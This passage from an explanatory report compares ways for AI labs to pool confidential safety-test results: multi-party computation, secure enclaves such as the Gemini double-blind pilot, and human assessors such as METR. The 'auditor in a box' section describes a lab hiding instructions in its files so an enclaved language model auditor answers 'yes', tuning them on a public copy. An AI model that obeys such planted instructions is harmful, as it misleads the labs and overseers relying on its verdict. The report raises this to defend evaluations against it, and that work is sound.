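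The earlier cases are an encouraging sign that organisations will take part, but they provide little evidence about whether participants will be honest. The farmers needed a price, the Boston employers had promised to help measure a wage gap, and the SCRAM firms wanted to know where to spend their security budgets. None of them was defending a public claim that the result could contradict, as lab A would be. The organisers also never had to show that a particular participant had lied about itself, and their systems could not have shown it.

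SCRAM's team held several practice sessions with dummy data before anyone entered real figures. Labs could practise with scores that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, where a mistake would reveal nothing new. For the first secret round, they could average the refusal rates of their own models, which would not test any one lab's claim. The firms SCRAM approached had asked to see a result before contributing data, and a successful round would give hesitant labs one.

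## Enclaves and trusted assessors as alternatives

So far the labs have entered only finished results into MPC, such as a score or a list of grades. They ran the tests on their own machines, where nobody else could watch, which creates most of the opportunities for cheating. The labs could run the whole test on secret shares, keeping both A's model and B's prompts hidden, but this is extremely slow for a large model. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, can run the test with both hidden at almost normal speed, if the labs trust the chip. A human assessor can read the evidence and ask questions.

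### Running a model on shares

Suppose B wants to test A's model without showing A its prompts, and A refuses to hand over its weights. A and B could each run a server, split the weights and the prompts into shares, and compute the model's answers without either lab seeing the other's secret. The arithmetic is the same as before, but squaring the labs' four scores took only four secret multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion for every token. The model also applies functions such as exponentials and maxima, which require comparisons, to huge numbers of hidden values.

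*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) reports the running time and data transfer of a system that tests models on private data sets. The system ran on two cloud machines with a fast connection, each with an Nvidia H100 chip. Llama2-7B took 0.053 seconds per test item without MPC and 12.3 seconds with it, about 230 times as long. The full test of 5,153 items therefore takes nearly 18 hours under MPC instead of under five minutes, and the machines exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, the Amazon price used in *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), the data transfer alone would cost about 4,000 dollars.

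Even so, 12 seconds was a big improvement. The first MPC run of a model this size took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI models sold as cloud services.

Progress since then has been slower. The *TRUCE* measurements relied on Sigma, which uses function secret sharing. This technique splits a function, such as "is this number below 95?", into two keys, one for each server. As in the comparison protocol described earlier, the servers publish the hidden number plus a random mask. Each server then applies its key to the masked value, and the two results are shares of the answer. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) builds these keys more efficiently. With a 64-token input, it ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 for Sigma on the same hardware. Each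 run also used up 160 gigabytes of keys and other prepared material.

Each such run produces only one new token. The time rises steadily with the length of the input, and extrapolating down to a single token gives about 4.8 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take 11 days. Processing many prompts together would shorten this. Huang and colleagues increased Sigma's throughput about 25-fold on BERT-Base, a much smaller model, by running 128 inputs at once, or about sixfold counting preparation. But lab A's model is probably far larger than 8 billion parameters.

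Distance between the servers adds further delay. Processing one input with BERT-Base, which has only 110 million parameters, took 33 to 47 seconds, excluding preparation, on simulated long-distance networks, compared with about two seconds or less on local ones. Huang and colleagues consider the long-distance figures more realistic because servers in the same building are hard to keep independent.

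Ma and colleagues also assume more trust than the labs have. Their system protects only against passive adversaries, and they assume a dealer prepares the keys and treat the model's weights as public unless they say otherwise.

By comparison, the nine comparisons for the labs' count, range check and median take 1.7 seconds on a slow network, excluding preparation. MPC is therefore practical for combining scores but not yet for producing them with a large model. (Zero-knowledge proofs of A's answers are much cheaper, because A runs the model on data it can see, but for the same reason they don't hide B's prompts from A.)

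### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave hides its data from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders what code it is running. The proof is called attestation. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
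2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
4. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes, a new public key for the enclave, and a random number chosen by the user, which shows that the report isn't an old one.
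5. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with the enclave's public key and sends it.

Users can check from a hash that the software is the expected version, but not what that version does. They therefore need the source code and a way to rebuild the program from it and get exactly the same hash. Otherwise the enclave could work correctly while running a program that copies their data to somebody else.

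The four labs could compute their mean in an enclave. They would inspect a short program that reads four scores, prints the mean and shuts down, then check the attestation and send their scores. The enclave would give the same output as MPC with less communication, but the secrecy of every score would depend on the chip.

Enclaves are more useful for running the test itself, because they can hold A's weights and B's prompts together. But both sides may also want to hide some of their code. If A hides part of the program that runs its model, B can't tell whether that part sends out B's prompts. Trask and colleagues suggest an allow-list that lets the hidden code call only approved public functions, such as one that adds two arrays, which have no way to send data out.

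### Testing Gemini without seeing the prompts

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a small 2024 trial of an early version of this arrangement, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a biology data set in place of the institute's secret tests. It took 28 minutes with all the participants on one call, of which 71 seconds was computation and the rest was spent agreeing what to run.

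The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through confidential tests in an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that lets each side approve the other's code. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, which worked with the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

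| | Google DeepMind | The evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Put into the enclave | The model's weights and the software that runs it | Encrypted test prompts |
| Could not see | The prompts | The weights |

AVERI used prompts from an MLCommons reserve that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute brought its own prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore.

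In the general design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave before it shuts down. In the MLCommons test, however, the evaluator, AVERI, decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them. Seeing the answers made human grading possible, but B, C and D would have to decide whether they want to see every answer, and A would have to decide whether to let them.

Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, so the pilot provides no evidence about the model's safety. It does show that a company will put a commercial model into such an arrangement, which was the main uncertainty after the GPT-2 trial.

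They put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, citing a 2023 Nvidia blog post. That figure is plausible for large models, since Rajore and colleagues had measured about 1 per cent for Llama2-7B on an H100, though they measured about 18 per cent for BERT-Base, which handles an item in little more than a millisecond. As in 2024, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

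### Whoever holds the machine

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google's engineers found it too hard to rewrite the Gemini software with only public components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system image, because the build process uses private signing keys.

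AVERI therefore had to trust Google in several places, as well as Intel and Nvidia. This arrangement still protects the prompts better than an ordinary API, where Google would receive them in plain text. But the protection is weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests, and a rival lab would probably be less willing than AVERI to accept it.

Physical access to the machine is a more serious problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge attestation reports, and showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protections. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when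 they write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory chips.

It therefore matters which lab hosts the enclave. If B hosts it, B has physical access to a machine that holds A's weights. If A hosts it, A could attack the machine to read B's prompts or forge a good score. A would almost certainly insist on hosting, because its weights are worth far more than any test result. B could ask for an assessor to watch the machine during the test. Alternatively, the labs could use a data centre that belongs to neither, though its operator would then hold both labs' secrets.

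B also needs A's cooperation to load the weights into an enclave, whereas it can test a released model through the API without asking. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's help.

If A does cooperate, the enclave can hash the weights it loads, and everyone can compare the hash with A's public commitment. This prevents A from substituting a more cautious model, which signed API answers could not do. Hashing takes about a minute for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which describes a system for asking questions about several parties' private data. The enclave can also calculate and sign the score, which prevents B from inventing answers or changing the result.

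### An auditor in a box

A program in an enclave can count refusals, but it can't easily determine why C measured 90 and D measured 82. A 2026 proposal called "auditor in a box" would put an openly available language model inside the enclave to read both sides' private files. The labs would first sign a plan that fixes the model, its instructions, the files it may read and the form of its answer. For example, C and D could submit their grading rules and ask whether both sets define a refusal the same way. A simple filter would let only "yes" or "no" out of the enclave, so even a misbehaving model could reveal at most one bit.

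Such a question would be very hard to express as arithmetic on shares. The running time is modest too. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, an 8-billion-parameter model answered in 1.9 seconds, and a second check for leaked secrets took 8.6 seconds. If the check found a leak, rewording the answer took another 29.4 seconds.

The attestation proves which model read the files, but not that it interpreted them correctly. D could also hide instructions in its files telling the model to answer "yes". Since the model is public, D could test these instructions on its own copy until they worked reliably. The labs could make this harder by choosing at random among several models after everyone has submitted their files. They would also need an appeal procedure in which a lab that objects to an answer can submit more evidence or ask a follow-up question inside the enclave.

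### What METR could see and publish

Human assessors can follow up on a surprise without asking for a new program, if the lab lets them. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose.

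The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which earlier agreements with METR had sometimes given them. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But they had considerable control over what went into it:

- A company could remove or anonymise any confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
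- A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

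The pilot weakens one argument for MPC. Four competitors gave a single outsider information far more sensitive than a refusal rate, so the official whom every lab trusts is at least somewhat realistic. If the labs will trust one assessor this way, the assessor can collect the scores of 97, 91, 90 and 82 and calculate the mean without cryptography.

METR's process discouraged results such as a pooled safety score. METR had information about all four companies and chose not to draw attention to differences between them. With MPC, the labs agree on the outputs before anyone knows which labs they will embarrass, and nobody has to risk a working relationship by announcing them. The agreement would still have to prevent labs from withdrawing silently.

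### Proposed verification bodies

Companies and legislators want to make outside assessment more regular. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That body might write the labs' test specification.

李 adds that the working group had not decided how the body would split testing with CAISI, the US government centre that already tests some AI models. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for its growing workload. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments, and critics feared that the body could become a barrier to competitors. If three of the four labs in the example wrote the specification and the fourth had no say, the fourth would have good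 reason to dispute a bad result.

Other proposals would put assessors inside the companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to make labs embed outside evaluators in their development process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such teams to have "employee-like access". With that access, evaluators could see a lab's complete list of test runs and check whether it had submitted only its best one. Neither MPC nor an enclave can detect this from a single submitted score.

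Governments could also license private verification organisations. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Licensing would hold verifiers to minimum standards, and they could lose their licences for falling short. But if labs can choose and pay their own verifier, the most lenient one may attract the most customers. The licensing authority could prevent this by assigning verifiers to labs at random and paying them from a common fund.

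Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She also wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the people they affect, and a duty to fix deficiencies. She points to the limitations of outside assessment in finance and aviation. Her objection also applies to a pooled score. If the labs publish that A's model falls short of 95 and nobody has to act on it, the choice between MPC, enclaves and assessors matters little.

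### Comparing the three approaches

The table assumes that each lab runs its own MPC server and that the labs use additive sharing.

| | MPC on finished scores | Test in an enclave | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the labs trust? | No other lab with their scores, but every lab to enter an honest one | The chip makers, the host of the machine and the software | The assessor's honesty, judgement and security |
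| What stays secret? | Each score, except for what the result gives away | The weights and prompts, and the answers if the labs agree | Whatever the assessor keeps out of its report, though the assessor sees it |
| Does anyone check the inputs? | Only whether a score is possible, unless the labs add other evidence | The enclave runs the test, but the prompts may be unfair | The assessor can read the transcripts and repeat the test |
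| Can anyone ask an unexpected question? | No, only compute the agreed functions | Only after both sides approve new code | Yes, within the access the lab allows |
| What does it cost? | Seconds of computing, after long negotiations | Slightly more computing than usual, plus legal work and code review | Weeks or months of expert work |

The options also differ in what a breach would expose. Someone who breaks into one lab's MPC server would find random shares and perhaps that lab's own score. An assessor's laptop might hold confidential files from all four labs, and a compromised enclave could expose the weights of A's model. A lab may therefore reasonably put a small or older model in an enclave, as Google did with a Flash Lite model, long before it does the same with its best unreleased model.

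Computing cost is a poor reason to choose between multi-party computation, an enclave and a trusted assessor. Pooling four scores costs almost nothing with any of them, and the enclave's overhead is too small to matter. The labs will spend most of their money on people to write specifications and negotiate contracts, which every method requires, and on people to review code and read transcripts.

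### Signed scores, pooled under MPC

The labs can use both methods, with assessors checking the tests and MPC combining the numbers that nobody wants to disclose. The simplest combination is signed inputs, as described earlier, with a different assessor for each lab. Besides supervising the test and signing one score, each assessor would read a sample of the transcripts, and the labs would give up the right to withdraw. D could then enter 0 only with a dishonest assessor's help. The cryptography would add little to the cost of hiring four assessors.

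Using a separate assessor for each lab also makes differences in grading easier to miss. One assessor working with all four labs might notice that D counts a partial answer as a failure and C doesn't, while four separate assessors would each find that their own lab had followed its rules. The assessors could reduce this risk by grading the same practice transcripts before the test, or by using an auditor in a box to compare the grading rules.

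An enclave could replace some of the supervision. Suppose an enclave runs D's prompts on A's model and measures a refusal rate of 82 per cent. It could split the score into 861, 54, 330 and 837, the same shares as in the earlier example, and encrypt each for a different server. D would have no chance to change the score. If D received only the pooled result, it wouldn't know this score and so couldn't subtract it from the total to learn about the others. The assessor would still have to check that D's prompts were fair, and grade the answers if the labs didn't trust an AI grader.

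Combining the methods makes the most sense when no single assessor is acceptable to everyone. In September 2026 Elon Musk called for American labs and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. American companies gave METR their confidential information, but a Chinese lab might well refuse to do the same, and an American lab would be unlikely to open its files to an assessor chosen in Beijing. Each side could use its own assessors and share only signed scores under MPC, with servers in both countries. Each would still have to trust the scores signed by the other's assessors, so the assessors would need to run some of the same prompts and compare results.
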